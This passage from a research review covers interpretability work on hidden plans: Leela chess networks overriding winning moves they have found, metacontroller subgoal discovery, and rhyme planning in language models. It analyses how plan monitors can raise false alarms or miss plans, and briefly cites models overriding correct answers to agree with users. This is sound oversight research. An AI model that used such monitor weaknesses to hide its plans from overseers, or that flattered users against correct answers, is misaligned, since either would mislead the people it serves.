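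These results show that look-ahead generally operates in forgotten puzzles, but not that the network found all 8,648 solutions by looking ahead. A stricter test used 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the right move ranked first after layer 13. Cutting the layer-12 link removed the right move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when the researchers cut all the head's other links instead. Cutting a similar link in layer 13 as well raised the figure to 44.4%. The share of solutions that depended on look-ahead could be higher, because information about the third move can take other routes.

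### What overrides the winning move

In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranks first after the last layer's attention step. Only that layer's feed-forward step (its MLP) remains, so the switch to another move happens there.

Since the network so often swaps a sacrifice for a quiet move, Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play, meaning cautious chess. To measure it, they borrowed hand-written formulas from an older chess program, Stockfish 8, that score features such as the safety of a player's king. For each layer they computed

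$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\left(c(s_m) - c(s)\right)$$

where $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability of move $m$ after layer $\ell$, $c(s)$ is the score of the current position and $c(s_m)$ is the score after the move. Suppose one move raises king safety by 20 points and the only alternative lowers it by 40. A layer that gives each move 50% has a score of −10, and a layer that gives the safer move 90% has a score of +14. Across 10,000 positions from ordinary computer games, the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats, and put less weight on attack.

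They then steered the network against this preference. They used the ordinary positions to find the change in activations that would make the network give more weight to the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations the opposite way after layer 13. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which they had used to choose the direction or strength of the push. On a separate set of 10,000 general puzzles, the network solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had solved, which raised its success rate from 88.6% to 92.5%. Random pushes helped much less.

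The 71.7% figure may overstate how much of the failure is due to caution. In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the right first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so any push towards such moves would solve many of them. The same steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that the network hadn't solved after any layer, so there was no earlier solution to recover.

Sandmann and colleagues checked whether their steering directions merely favoured certain types of move. Such a preference explained part of the effect, but three of the four safety-related directions worked better than expected from that preference alone. When they steered at layer 2, the right move's probability hardly changed until late in the network, and about three quarters of the gain came in the final layer. This is good evidence that the steering weakens a process that happens at the end of the network. They haven't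 identified the mechanism in the final layer that overrides the right move.

The network seems to have learned a preference for safer moves that works in most games, and applied it to rare positions where it fails. It is trained to predict how often Leela's search will visit each move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average. The training target would therefore have favoured the solution, but such positions probably never came up in training.

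### What a plan monitor would get wrong

A monitor that decodes a plan and assumes the agent will follow it can raise a false alarm even when the decoding is correct. Showing that the plan causally influences the output doesn't rule this out, because in many forgotten puzzles the winning line has such an influence and the network still plays another move.

The puzzle counts give a rough idea of the possible error rate. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever the winning move ranked first after layer 13 would raise about 21,900 alarms across the solved and forgotten puzzles, and 3,781 of them (17%) would be false. It would also miss about 5,500 winning moves that reach first place only in the last layer. These rates wouldn't carry over to other settings, because the researchers selected difficult puzzles and left out those that the network didn't solve at any layer.

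A probe for later moves would also need the target square of the correct first move, which Sandmann and colleagues supplied to get 79% accuracy on forgotten puzzles. A real monitor would probably take the first move from the network's output. In these puzzles that move is wrong, so the monitor would look for the rest of the plan in the wrong place.

An override can also lead a monitor to overestimate how well the network will play. A monitor meant to prevent blunders would decode a forced checkmate and report no problem, but the network would then play another move and lose.

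The simplest safeguard is to compare the first step of the decoded plan with the action the agent is about to take. This is easy in chess because the network's output is available before the move is played. If the two differ, the network is not following that line, at least for now. If a plan's harmful step is 50 actions away, the early steps might all match, and the agent might depart from the plan only at the end.

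An alarm about a plan the system doesn't carry out can still show what the system is capable of. With Leela's normal search switched on, the same network plays the right move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles after examining up to 8 positions, and in 99.1% after examining up to 2,048. A developer who dismissed these alarms after testing only the network without search would be wrong about the complete program. Steering has a similar effect, so a fairly small change to a system could lead it to carry out a plan that the earlier version never did.

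### Would the same thing happen outside chess?

Sandmann and colleagues think networks outside chess could also find the right answer and act on a different one, because their explanation doesn't depend on chess. Training rewards a network for doing well on average, so it learns habits that are usually right, and in an unusual case a habit can conflict with an answer the network has computed. The researchers found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks of various sizes, although they did the causal tests on only one.

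They also cite related findings in language models. Halawi and colleagues (2024) found that correct answers could be read from intermediate layers but disappeared in later ones when the prompt contained false examples. Wang and colleagues (2026) reported something similar when a model was inclined to agree with the user. These studies concern answers rather than plans, but in both cases later layers overrode a correct answer from earlier ones.

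Puzzles exaggerate the problem because their solutions often break the usual rules of good play. Even so, the results on the 10,000 general puzzles imply that Leela found the solution and then played another move in only about 450 of them. In ordinary games, the last layer improves play by about 600 rating points. Leela also rescales the residual stream differently from most current language models, and nobody has tested whether this makes late overrides more likely.

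Leela's network also chooses its move in a single pass, whereas a language-model agent can write out its reasoning and return to an option it first passed over. That might correct many overrides, as search does for Leela. Sandmann and colleagues are less optimistic, because training can reward only the chains of thought that a reasoning model produces. Suppose a habit is so strong that the right chain appears once in 1,000 attempts. If training samples 16 attempts at a problem, the chance that any of them contains the right chain is less than 2%, so the habit will usually go uncorrected.

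I think overrides probably occur outside chess, though nobody knows how often. The objection that puzzles are unusual may matter less for monitoring than it seems. Developers train agents to avoid harmful actions, so the plans an overseer most wants to detect conflict with trained habits, much as sacrifices conflict with Leela's bias toward safe moves. Overrides could therefore be more common among those plans than among the agent's ordinary ones.

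## Subgoals discovered and controlled inside a sequence model

In Sokoban and chess, researchers could guess what a plan would look like inside the network, because both games are about moving pieces from square to square. For most tasks, they have no such basis for a guess. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained a second network, the metacontroller, to discover a model's subgoals without labels. The metacontroller steers the model towards one subgoal for many steps and then switches to another. In two navigation tasks, it recovered the subgoals the researchers had built in. It also avoided a common problem with options (multi-step behaviours) learned from reward, which often collapse into single steps or one option that never ends.

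### Two tasks made of subgoals

The first task takes place on a 7-by-7 grid with four walls and eight coloured cells. The agent moves one cell at a time and has to visit certain colours in a set order. It fails if it steps on the wrong colour or takes more than 100 steps. The walls and colours move to random positions at the start of every episode, so the agent can't memorise a route.

The colours form four fixed pairs, A, B, C and D, and visiting both colours of a pair in order counts as one subgoal. Each of the 16 training tasks consists of three subgoals, such as A-C-B. The test task, A-B-C-D-A-B, is twice as long, and it is harder still because the training tasks never go from A to B, B to C, C to D or D to A.

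In the second task, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant walks between coloured cells in a 4-by-4 arena with one wall. Each colour is a subgoal. The ant has up to 500 time steps, and at each one it sets the force on eight joints. The training tasks have three colours and the test task has four, again in an order made up entirely of new transitions.

For each environment, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a base model on recordings of other agents doing the training tasks. It was a six-layer transformer for the grid and an eight-layer recurrent network for the ant. The recordings contained observations and actions, but no rewards, task descriptions or subgoal labels. The model learned by minimising

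$$L = \sum_t \left[ -\ln p(a_t \mid o_{1:t}) - \lambda \ln p(o_{t+1} \mid o_{1:t}) \right]$$

where $a_t$ is the next action, $o_{1:t}$ is everything observed so far, and $\lambda$ sets how much it matters to predict the next observation as well.

To predict actions well, the model has to infer where the recorded agent is heading. If red and green both lie to the north, a first step north is consistent with either destination. If the agent then turns left towards red, further steps left become more likely. Representing the subgoal therefore improves the model's predictions, although the model is never explicitly trained to represent it.

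The model's representation is initially an estimate of another agent's subgoal. When the model acts for itself, it samples an action that it predicts such an agent would take, and that action becomes part of the evidence for its next prediction. It may therefore settle on a subgoal gradually, as its own actions rule out the alternatives.

### Where a subgoal is readable and where it is controllable

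Kobayashi and colleagues trained linear probes to read the current subgoal from the grid model's residual stream. Accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% roughly halfway through the network. Guessing among the four subgoals would score about 25%. The probes became more confident in the right subgoal as the agent took more steps, so some of the errors probably occurred before the recording had revealed the subgoal. The subgoal stayed readable in the later layers, although accuracy fell near the output in the models trained longest.

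Next, the researchers tested where they could change the subgoal. They froze the base model and inserted a controller between two of its layers, which changed the activations $e$ by

$$e \leftarrow e + U e$$

They trained a separate matrix $U$ for each subgoal, using the true labels. For the test task, they switched on the matrices in the required order. The base model then completed the new, longer sequences with a high success rate, even though its weights had not changed. This worked best when the controller was near the middle of the network and less well towards either end.

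Because $U$ multiplies the current activations, the same matrix can have different effects in different situations. This probably matters for a subgoal such as "go to blue", which calls for a left turn in one place and a right turn in another. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every step. *Internalizing LLM Reasoning via Discovery and Replay of Latent Actions* (2026) explains that a fixed direction that helps a language model explore ideas may hinder it when it needs to check them.

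A subgoal can be readable in layers where it is hard to control. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest this is because the network needs several layers to turn a subgoal into a movement. A controller in the middle leaves enough layers after it to compute the direction. Near the output, the network has largely settled the movement. The subgoal can still be readable there because earlier contents tend to stay in the residual stream, but the remaining layers may no longer use it, like the number $a$ in the corridor agent.

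An overseer could therefore read the subgoal from a late layer, but should try the middle layers to change it. If steering at a late layer has little effect, the network may still use subgoals.

### How the metacontroller works

The controllers in that experiment depended on people to label the subgoals and switch between them. The metacontroller learns to do both. Kobayashi and colleagues attach it to the middle of the frozen base model and train it on further recordings. For each recording:

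1. The base model processes the whole episode, and the metacontroller compresses the mid-depth activations, from the first step to the last, into a summary.
2. At each time step, an encoder combines this summary with the current activations and the history so far, and proposes a candidate code $\tilde z_t$. This is a list of eight numbers, which the encoder samples from a normal distribution with a mean and spread that it has computed.
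3. A switching gate produces a number $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1, which determines how much of the candidate to let in.
4. A decoder converts the resulting controller code $z_t$ into a matrix $U_t$, which changes the base model's activations as before.
5. The base model predicts the next action, and training adjusts the metacontroller to make that prediction more accurate.

The update in the third step is

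$$z_t = \beta_t \tilde z_t + (1 - \beta_t) z_{t-1}$$

With the gate shut ($\beta_t = 0$), the old code stays. With the gate fully open ($\beta_t = 1$), the candidate replaces it. Here is an invented example with a code of one number instead of eight:

| Time step | Gate $\beta_t$ | Candidate $\tilde z_t$ | Code $z_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −1.20 | 0.70 |
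| 4 | 1 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.50 |

The code stays near 0.80 for three steps, apart from a small leak at step 3, and then jumps to −0.50. If the gate had been half open at step 5, the code would have become 0.20, a mixture that might not stand for any subgoal.

The encoder receives the rest of the episode because the start of a movement is often ambiguous. When the recorded agent takes its first step north, only its later steps show whether it was going to red or green. Using those steps, the encoder can supply the right code from the beginning. The gate, by contrast, depends only on the current activations, the history and the previous code.

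An encoder that sees the future could simply pass each coming action to the base model through the code. To prevent this, the training adds a penalty for candidates whose distribution differs from a standard normal one. For a single number with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the penalty is proportional to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(m^2 + s^2 - 1 - \ln s^2\right)$$

A precise candidate, with $m = 1$ and $s = 0.1$, incurs a penalty of about 2.3, while pure noise, with $m = 0$ and $s = 1$, incurs none. When the gate is shut, the candidate has no effect, so the encoder can propose noise and avoid the penalty. The encoder can therefore help the base model with the smallest total penalty by sending a precise code when the subgoal changes and holding it until the next change. This encourages long-lasting codes even though training doesn't penalise switching directly.

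The parts correspond fairly closely to those of Sutton and colleagues' options:

| Part of an option | Counterpart in the metacontroller |
|---|---|
| Label of the current option | Controller code $z_t$ |
| Internal policy | Base model with the matrix $U_t$ applied |
| Termination condition | Switching gate $\beta_t$ |
| Initiation set | None, since a new code can start in any state |
| Policy that chooses options | Encoder during discovery, and later a policy learned from reward |

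Options come in a fixed list, whereas a controller code can take any value, and many nearby codes may all mean "go to blue". An observer would therefore have to map which regions of the code space lead to which subgoals.

### Do the gates open at the right moments?

Kobayashi and colleagues compared the gate with the true subgoals in three example episodes from each environment. The gate stayed close to 0 most of the time and jumped close to 1 when the subgoal changed. They describe the match for the ant as essentially perfect, which is impressive because its movements are continuous, with no obvious breaks. However, six plotted episodes aren't enough to establish an error rate.

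The researchers tested the codes separately, because a gate could open at the right times even if the codes meant little. They let the ant wander under randomly sampled codes and recorded which one was active when it reached each colour. They then inserted those codes into other episodes. Switching to a code for a particular colour at step 30 raised the share of episodes in which the ant reached that colour from 23% to 36%. Using a code to send the ant straight from colour 0 to colour 1, a transition absent from its training, raised the success rate from 10% to 24%.

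So a code keeps some of its meaning in new layouts and at new positions in a sequence. But most of these forced switches failed. The test was demanding because the ant had rarely seen an agent turn back from one colour towards another, and the researchers had collected the codes from noisy random behaviour. Even so, a monitor that used these codes to predict the ant's destination would often be wrong.

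### Why the base model has to stay frozen

When Kobayashi and colleagues trained both networks together, letting each adapt to the other, the metacontroller usually switched once at the start of an episode and never again. This is the familiar failure in which a single option covers the whole task.

Varying the weight on the penalty for informative codes showed a difference between freezing the base model and training it jointly. With a frozen base model, at one point slightly more information in the codes made the predictions much better, and the switches lined up with the subgoals there. This jump disappeared with joint training.

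A plausible explanation is that the encoder, which sees the whole episode, can represent the entire route in one code at the start. A base model that is still training can learn to decode it, but a frozen one has learned to represent only the current subgoal, so the metacontroller has to supply subgoals one at a time. Kobayashi and colleagues draw a related conclusion, that next-action prediction gives the base model internal representations that already correspond to subgoals.

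For the grid, joint training started both networks from random weights, so the lack of pretraining could explain the failure. For the ant, the base model started from its pretrained weights and the subgoal structure still disappeared, which is stronger evidence for freezing the base model. The evidence is still too narrow to establish that freezing is essential, because each comparison used one base model chosen at random, with ten training runs at each setting, and the researchers judged by hand whether the switches matched the subgoals.

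*Dynamic Latent Routing* (2026) instead trains a set of steering codes jointly with a language model. Each code is a discrete, directly observable choice, which makes it much easier to study than a pattern in the activations. But an observable code needn't correspond to a subgoal, as the single code from Kobayashi and colleagues' joint training shows.

### Internal reinforcement learning

The discovered codes also gave Kobayashi and colleagues a new way to train an agent. In the test tasks, the agent gets a reward of 1 if it completes the whole sequence and 0 otherwise. The usual method would let the pretrained model try the task many times, sampling one action after another, and reinforce the attempts that did better than average. The researchers score each attempt by

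$$A = \frac{R - \bar R}{\sigma_R + \delta}$$

where $R$ is its reward, $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the batch, and $\delta$ is a small constant. If every attempt fails, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing.

That is almost always what happens here. The base model tends to repeat subgoal orders from its training, and random variation in single moves rarely produces a new order. Kobayashi and colleagues put the base model's chance of completing a test task at roughly one in a million, so a batch of 1,024 attempts has about a 0.1% chance of containing any success. By comparison, an agent that picked one of the grid's four subgoals at random six times, and always reached the one it picked, would complete the test task once in 4,096 attempts.

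Internal reinforcement learning lets the agent explore in this second way. It replaces the encoder with a new policy that sees only present and past activations, keeps the base model, the decoder and the gate fixed, and rounds the gate to fully open or fully shut. The policy picks a code, the base model acts under it until the gate opens, and the policy picks again. Reward changes only the policy's choice of codes, so the base model is in effect part of the environment.

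Choosing a code for each subgoal, rather than every joint force, makes success more likely and easier to learn from. In a 500-step episode, the ant produces 4,000 joint forces, and a single reward at the end gives little indication of which ones mattered. If the policy chooses one code for each of the four subgoals, it produces only 32 numbers.

Internal reinforcement learning reached a high success rate in both environments, while four alternatives failed to learn within a million episodes:

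- ordinary reinforcement learning on the base model's actions;
- CompILE, an earlier method that looks for reusable segments in the recordings themselves instead of in a pretrained model's activations;
- internal reinforcement learning with a metacontroller trained jointly with its base model;
- internal reinforcement learning with a metacontroller whose gate was always open, during discovery as well as afterwards.

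The always-open version is the most informative comparison. It succeeded often at the start, so the codes helped it find solutions even when they changed at every step, but it couldn't learn a reliable policy from those successes. Holding a code for a whole subgoal therefore seems to help mainly by helping the agent learn which choices to repeat.

The comparison covers 30 runs per method in each environment, and the researchers tuned the settings of every method. But each environment had only one test task, built from the same subgoals as the training tasks. The method would have less of an advantage on a task that needed a new kind of subgoal, since neither the gate nor the decoder changes after discovery. Kobayashi and colleagues advise caution because the setting is so controlled.

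### What an overseer could read

Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that metacontrollers could help people interpret and control larger models. They compare metacontrollers with sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that splits a model's activations at one moment into many features. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) point out in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* that these features are often noisy or specific to a single token. A metacontroller carries its code from one step to the next, so it is better suited to finding something that lasts, such as a subgoal.

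An overseer could learn about as much from the code of an agent trained with internal reinforcement learning as from an option's label. With a reliable record of what each code does, the overseer could tell that the ant was heading for blue many steps before it arrived. It would be natural to check the agent again when the gate opens.

The code would indicate only the current subgoal, so at the start of A-B-C-D-A-B, a monitor would see A and none of the five subgoals after it. The policy that chooses the codes has its own memory and might store later subgoals there, but Kobayashi and colleagues didn't look for them. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, a monitor can often read a box's whole route.

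Most agents have no metacontroller choosing their subgoals. An overseer could attach one just to read the agent's subgoals, but the encoder would need activations from the rest of the episode, which don't exist while the agent is still running. The gate would still work, so a live monitor might detect that the subgoal had changed without identifying the new one. Even detecting the change requires activations that clearly indicate when to switch. Kobayashi and colleagues assume that they do in these environments. For harder cases, they propose training the gate with access to the future and then training a second version to reproduce its switches without that access.

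A developer could do the same for the codes by training a reader to predict, from the past alone, what the encoder would propose. The reader's predictions would probably be least certain just after a switch, when red and green are both still possible and a warning would be most useful. They might be better for an agent that chooses its subgoal before it moves, because its activations could then contain the choice before any action revealed it.

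*OLLM* (2026) uses a similar replacement in a language model, though over a much shorter distance. During training, its encoder uses the next token to pick one of a small set of codes. During generation, a policy picks the code using only the preceding text.

A subtler problem arises when someone reviews a finished episode, because the encoder's input includes the agent's arrival at blue. The encoder can therefore assign the code for blue to the first step, even if the model had not yet selected a subgoal. The code may summarise the behaviour very well and still be wrong about what the model represented at that step. An investigator could then conclude that an agent settled on a harmful subgoal earlier than it did. Probes that use only the activations up to each step would be a useful check.

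The metacontroller also needs clean examples. It got worse at compressing subgoals into codes as the recordings became messier, even though the base model developed usable subgoal representations when the recorded agents sometimes moved at random. The researchers therefore removed the random variation from the ant's recorded actions before training the metacontroller on them. A software agent's logs are full of failed commands, detours and abandoned attempts, and those are often the episodes an overseer most needs to understand.

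### Do the results extend to large language models?

Kobayashi and colleagues tested models with four to eight layers and a 256-dimensional residual stream, in environments that each had only four subgoals. They left large language models to future work. Later systems use some of the same components at a much larger scale, but for other purposes.

*CodeSkill* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a coding agent with 32 billion parameters codes at three timescales. One code represents the overall strategy and lasts for the whole task. A second represents the current subtask and stays the same until a gate opens, usually in response to a change such as a new error message. A third can change at every step. This is the closest example to an agent with plans at several horizons, much closer than the single code that steers the ant.

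However, the subtasks come from written descriptions of skills, not from the agent's activations. A copy of the same language model writes these descriptions after reading records of successful and failed attempts. The system then converts them into codes and places the codes before the agent's input, as a kind of numerical prompt. Its encoder also reads the whole sequence during training, so it shares the hindsight problem.

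The agent scored 32.6% on the hard part of the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, compared with 24.3% for the model it was built on. This suggests the codes are useful, but it doesn't show that the second code matches what the agent is working on, which an overseer would need in order to rely on that code.

*Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* shows that a learned gate can work inside an existing language model, gpt-oss-20b. This model sends each token to a few of its many "experts", which are interchangeable blocks within a layer. Each option is a set of experts the model may use, and a gate in each layer determines when to change the set. Training reduced the rate of changes from over 50% of tokens to below 5%, while the model kept up to 90% of its original accuracy. The method was designed to save memory, so a set that stays in place for many tokens needn't correspond to any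 subgoal.

Other developers have the agent write its subgoal down. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (2026), the subgoal is text that should persist across several tool calls and change when the agent completes or abandons the subgoal. An overseer can read this text without decoding anything, but it may leave out part of what the agent is doing.

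None of these systems extracts subgoals that an ordinary language model already represents, so they don't test Kobayashi and colleagues' main suggestion. Researchers could test it with an agent that writes down its subgoals. They could train a metacontroller on the agent's activations, without showing it the written subgoals, and check whether its gate opens when the written subgoal changes. They would also need to insert the discovered codes in new tasks and see whether the agent pursued the expected subgoal more often than the ant did.

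## Language models that choose a rhyme before writing the line

Several groups of researchers have used rhyming couplets (pairs of lines whose last words rhyme) to look for plans that an ordinary language model forms without writing them down. The last word of the second line has to rhyme and make sense after the words before it, so a writer does better to choose it early. Researchers know where to look for such a plan (around the line break) and what it should contain (a word or a sound). They mostly agree about which interventions change the rhyme, but disagree about which results count as planning.

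### "Rabbit" or "habit"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected that the model had improvised the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

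To trace the computation, the researchers trained a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates the model's MLP layers with a large set of features (here, 30 million). Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to one recognisable thing, such as a particular word. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. Because these calculations describe the transcoder, they checked the main conclusions by changing features in Claude itself.

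At the newline token, which ends the first line, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". From the fourth word onwards, this line differs from the original, so the stored word also affected the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features seem to have done this partly by activating features for comparisons, which made the word "like" more probable.

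The researchers also injected features for "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. With the "green" features injected, the model followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The couplet no longer rhymes, but the new line leads naturally to its last word.

In the carrot couplet, the researchers suppressed both candidate words and injected "green" at each token in turn. The last word changed only when they intervened at the newline, which is good evidence that the model had stored its choice there. But that test covers a single poem, and the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, either the transcoder missed the features or the model didn't plan. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment because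 Claude's weights are private, so the later studies use open models.

### Steering from the end of the first line

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) developed a simpler test and applied it to 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They grouped words into ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "king". For each family, they averaged a model's activations over 85 first lines that ended with a word from that family. They then steered the model from one family to another by adding 1.5 times the difference between the two averages to its activations at a single token.

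For example, after a first line ending in "brick", Gemma-2-9B favoured a second line that ended "enduring every trick". When the researchers steered it towards "-ain" rhymes, it favoured the ending "enduring sun and rain".

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. In most of them, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. Maar and colleagues conclude that unwritten planning occurs in every model they tested.

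That conclusion depends on what the last word's activations represent. "Brick" sets the rhyme, so making its activations resemble those of "rain" may do little more than editing the prompt would. A model that attended to "brick" only when it needed a rhyme would respond in the same way. *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (2025) describes an attention head in Llama 3.2 that could do this. It attends from the final token to the word the model has to rhyme with, and seems to copy information about that word's sound.

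Maar and colleagues therefore also tested whether the rest of the line prepares for the rhyme. They took a finished couplet, removed the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to supply the missing word. The remaining fragment, "And stood for years, enduring every", has no earlier line to rhyme with. If the model still tends to end it with a word like "trick", the words in the fragment must make that ending more likely.

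In all 23 models, this recovered the original rhyme family more often than chance. Steered lines led to the new family about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs. So the rhyme influences earlier words, although a model could produce this effect by using "brick" at every step, without choosing "trick" in advance.

### Readable at the newline, but rarely used there

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether models use the rhyme information stored at the newline. They studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. First, they trained linear probes at the newline to predict the last word of a couplet's second line, which came eight tokens later on average. These probes did much better than a guess based on word frequencies, while probes predicting eight tokens ahead in ordinary text did no better than such a guess.

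In the largest model of each family, probes on the newline also clearly outperformed probes on the opening tokens of the second line, even though those tokens are closer to the rhyme. The newline's advantage grew with model size. In Gemma-3, its largest lead over the next token rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion.

On the probe results alone, all three families seem to plan at the newline. But Ma and Rui then paired prompts with different rhymes, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear", and copied activations from the second into the first. The table shows how often the model adopted the second prompt's rhyme when they replaced one token's activations in every layer:

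| Model | Last word replaced | Newline replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the newline. Replacing the last word's activations in one layer at a time worked well in the model's early layers, but the effect dropped sharply around layer 30. Replacing the newline's activations became effective at about the same depth, with a peak success rate of 63% in layer 33. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 that carry rhyme information from the last word to the newline. Changing only what those heads carried gave the new rhyme in 57% of lines.

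These rates come from five pairs of prompts, so they are imprecise. The 95% interval for the 63% figure runs from 48% to 78%. But steering with a much larger set of lines gave the same pattern for the largest model in each family.

Even Gemma-3-27B doesn't need the copy of the rhyme information at the newline. When Maar and colleagues prevented later tokens from attending to the newline, the model could still prepare for the rhyme and rhyme well. It could also do this when they blocked attention to the last word before the newline, but not when they blocked both. The model seems to keep the information in both places and can use either one if it loses access to the other.

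In smaller models, the newline seems to play no such role. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried Lindsey and colleagues' intervention on four open models with 0.6 billion to 2.6 billion parameters. When he injected a word's features at the newline, the word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end of the line stayed the same.

Jacopin's method of finding features favours those that promote the next token, so it could have missed features for a planned word. He therefore also replaced all the activations at the newline with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. He thinks this limits where Lindsey and colleagues' finding applies but doesn't refute it.

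Jacopin also found that the position where an intervention works can be a poor guide to where a plan is located. In prompts that stopped just before the rhyming word, interventions on his rhyme features nearly always worked only at the final token. But interventions on random features also had their largest effects there, because the model predicts the next word directly from that token. An effect at a single position is therefore better evidence of a plan when the position is well before the word it changes, as it was in Claude.

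### Does the line prepare for its last word?

Hanna and Ameisen looked for both forward planning (of a later word) and backward planning (of the words leading up to it) in Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. In sentences like the one about the accountant, the 14-billion-parameter model usually wrote "an" when the noun required it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Suppressing the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely, and amplifying them often corrected the models' mistakes, which shows backward planning over a distance of one word.

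In couplets, the rhyme seems to have little influence on how the larger Qwen3 models start the second line. As the end approaches, features that represent "near the end of a line" become active and make the model attend to the end of the first line, where it picks up the sound it has to match. When Hanna and Ameisen amplified these features early in the line, most models rhymed more than two words too soon. When the researchers suppressed the features, the larger models rhymed less than 20% of the time, even on couplets they had previously rhymed correctly.

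Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for another sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is fairly high given that the best of them rhymed only about 60% of the time without this change. The researchers count this as forward planning.

To test for backward planning, the researchers took lines that the model had written with and without steering, removed the last word, and steered the model towards the new rhyme as it finished each line. If the steered lines had prepared for that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often from those lines, but it did so equally often from both sets.

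This seems to contradict Maar and colleagues, who also tested Qwen3 models and found preparation in all of them. But Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the model had only the unfinished second line as context. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and continued steering. Such a strong cue to the rhyme may let the model finish either line, which would make a small contribution from the preceding words hard to detect.

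Maar and colleagues' test is more sensitive, but it counts any preference above chance as success. Both results could be right if the wording of Qwen3's lines slightly favours their rhymes. Hanna and Ameisen also found that steering changed the middle of the line more than random sampling did in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, which fits this reading.

The larger models may also plan short phrases. Some couplets activated a feature for "night" before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen amplified that feature in an unrelated children's story, the model wrote that a girl "saw a cat in the night" instead of "saw a cat and started to follow it". Such successes were rare even in the 14-billion-parameter model, where only about 10% of the outputs contained the chosen word, made sense and had adapted the wording before it.

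### How far the findings can all be right

| Source | What the researchers changed | Where the change affected the rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Features for particular words | Newline in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Maar and colleagues | Average difference between two rhyme families | Last word in all 23 models, newline mainly in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B |
| Ma and Rui | All activations at one token | Last word in most models, newline only in Gemma-3-27B |
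| Hanna and Ameisen | Features for rhyming sounds | End of the first line, mainly in Qwen3 8B and 14B |

The two papers' measurements conflict much less than their conclusions. Maar and colleagues and Ma and Rui both find that most models respond to changes at the last word and few respond to changes at the newline. Ma and Rui conclude that only Gemma-3-27B uses the newline, but they didn't test Gemma-2-9B, so this doesn't contradict Maar and colleagues' results. Size alone can't explain which models use the newline, since Gemma-2-9B does and Llama-3 70B doesn't.

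The disagreement is mostly about whether the last word's activations contain a plan. Maar and colleagues count these activations as a plan because they affect the rhyme and the words before it. Ma and Rui say the same models depend on the rhyme word throughout the line, and use the term "planning site" only for the newline in Gemma-3-27B.

Before a model writes the second line of a rhyme, it may store the sound the line should end with or the specific word that will supply that sound. The first line fixes the sound, so a model that stores "-ick" may only be retaining information from its input. Several words have that sound, so a model that stores "trick" rather than "stick" before it starts the line has made a choice. The evidence from Claude concerns chosen words. Most of the evidence from open models concerns sounds, including the evidence that Gemma-3-27B moves rhyme information to the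 newline.

Maar and colleagues tried to steer models between two rhyming words, "night" and "light". Steering at the newline changed a word's probability by at most 20% in Gemma-2-9B and 50% in Gemma-3-27B. The experiment used one test prompt, but it suggests that the larger model may partly determine the rhyme word before it begins the line.

The methods also have different weaknesses. Steering adds an exaggerated difference that might never occur naturally, so it can show that a model responds to a signal but not that the model normally relies on it. Patching inserts activations that the model produced on another prompt, so it better tests how the model uses the information it usually has. However, replacing everything at a token doesn't reveal whether a sound or a word caused the effect. Features can separate the two, but only if the transcoder has captured the relevant ones.

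### Planning and improvising in the same model

Nainani and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B the carrot line, the same prompt for which Claude had planned, and it produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Nothing in the model met their conditions for planning, so Gemma had improvised the rhyme. The features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last step, when cues about sound combined with cues about compulsion from the phrase "had to grab".

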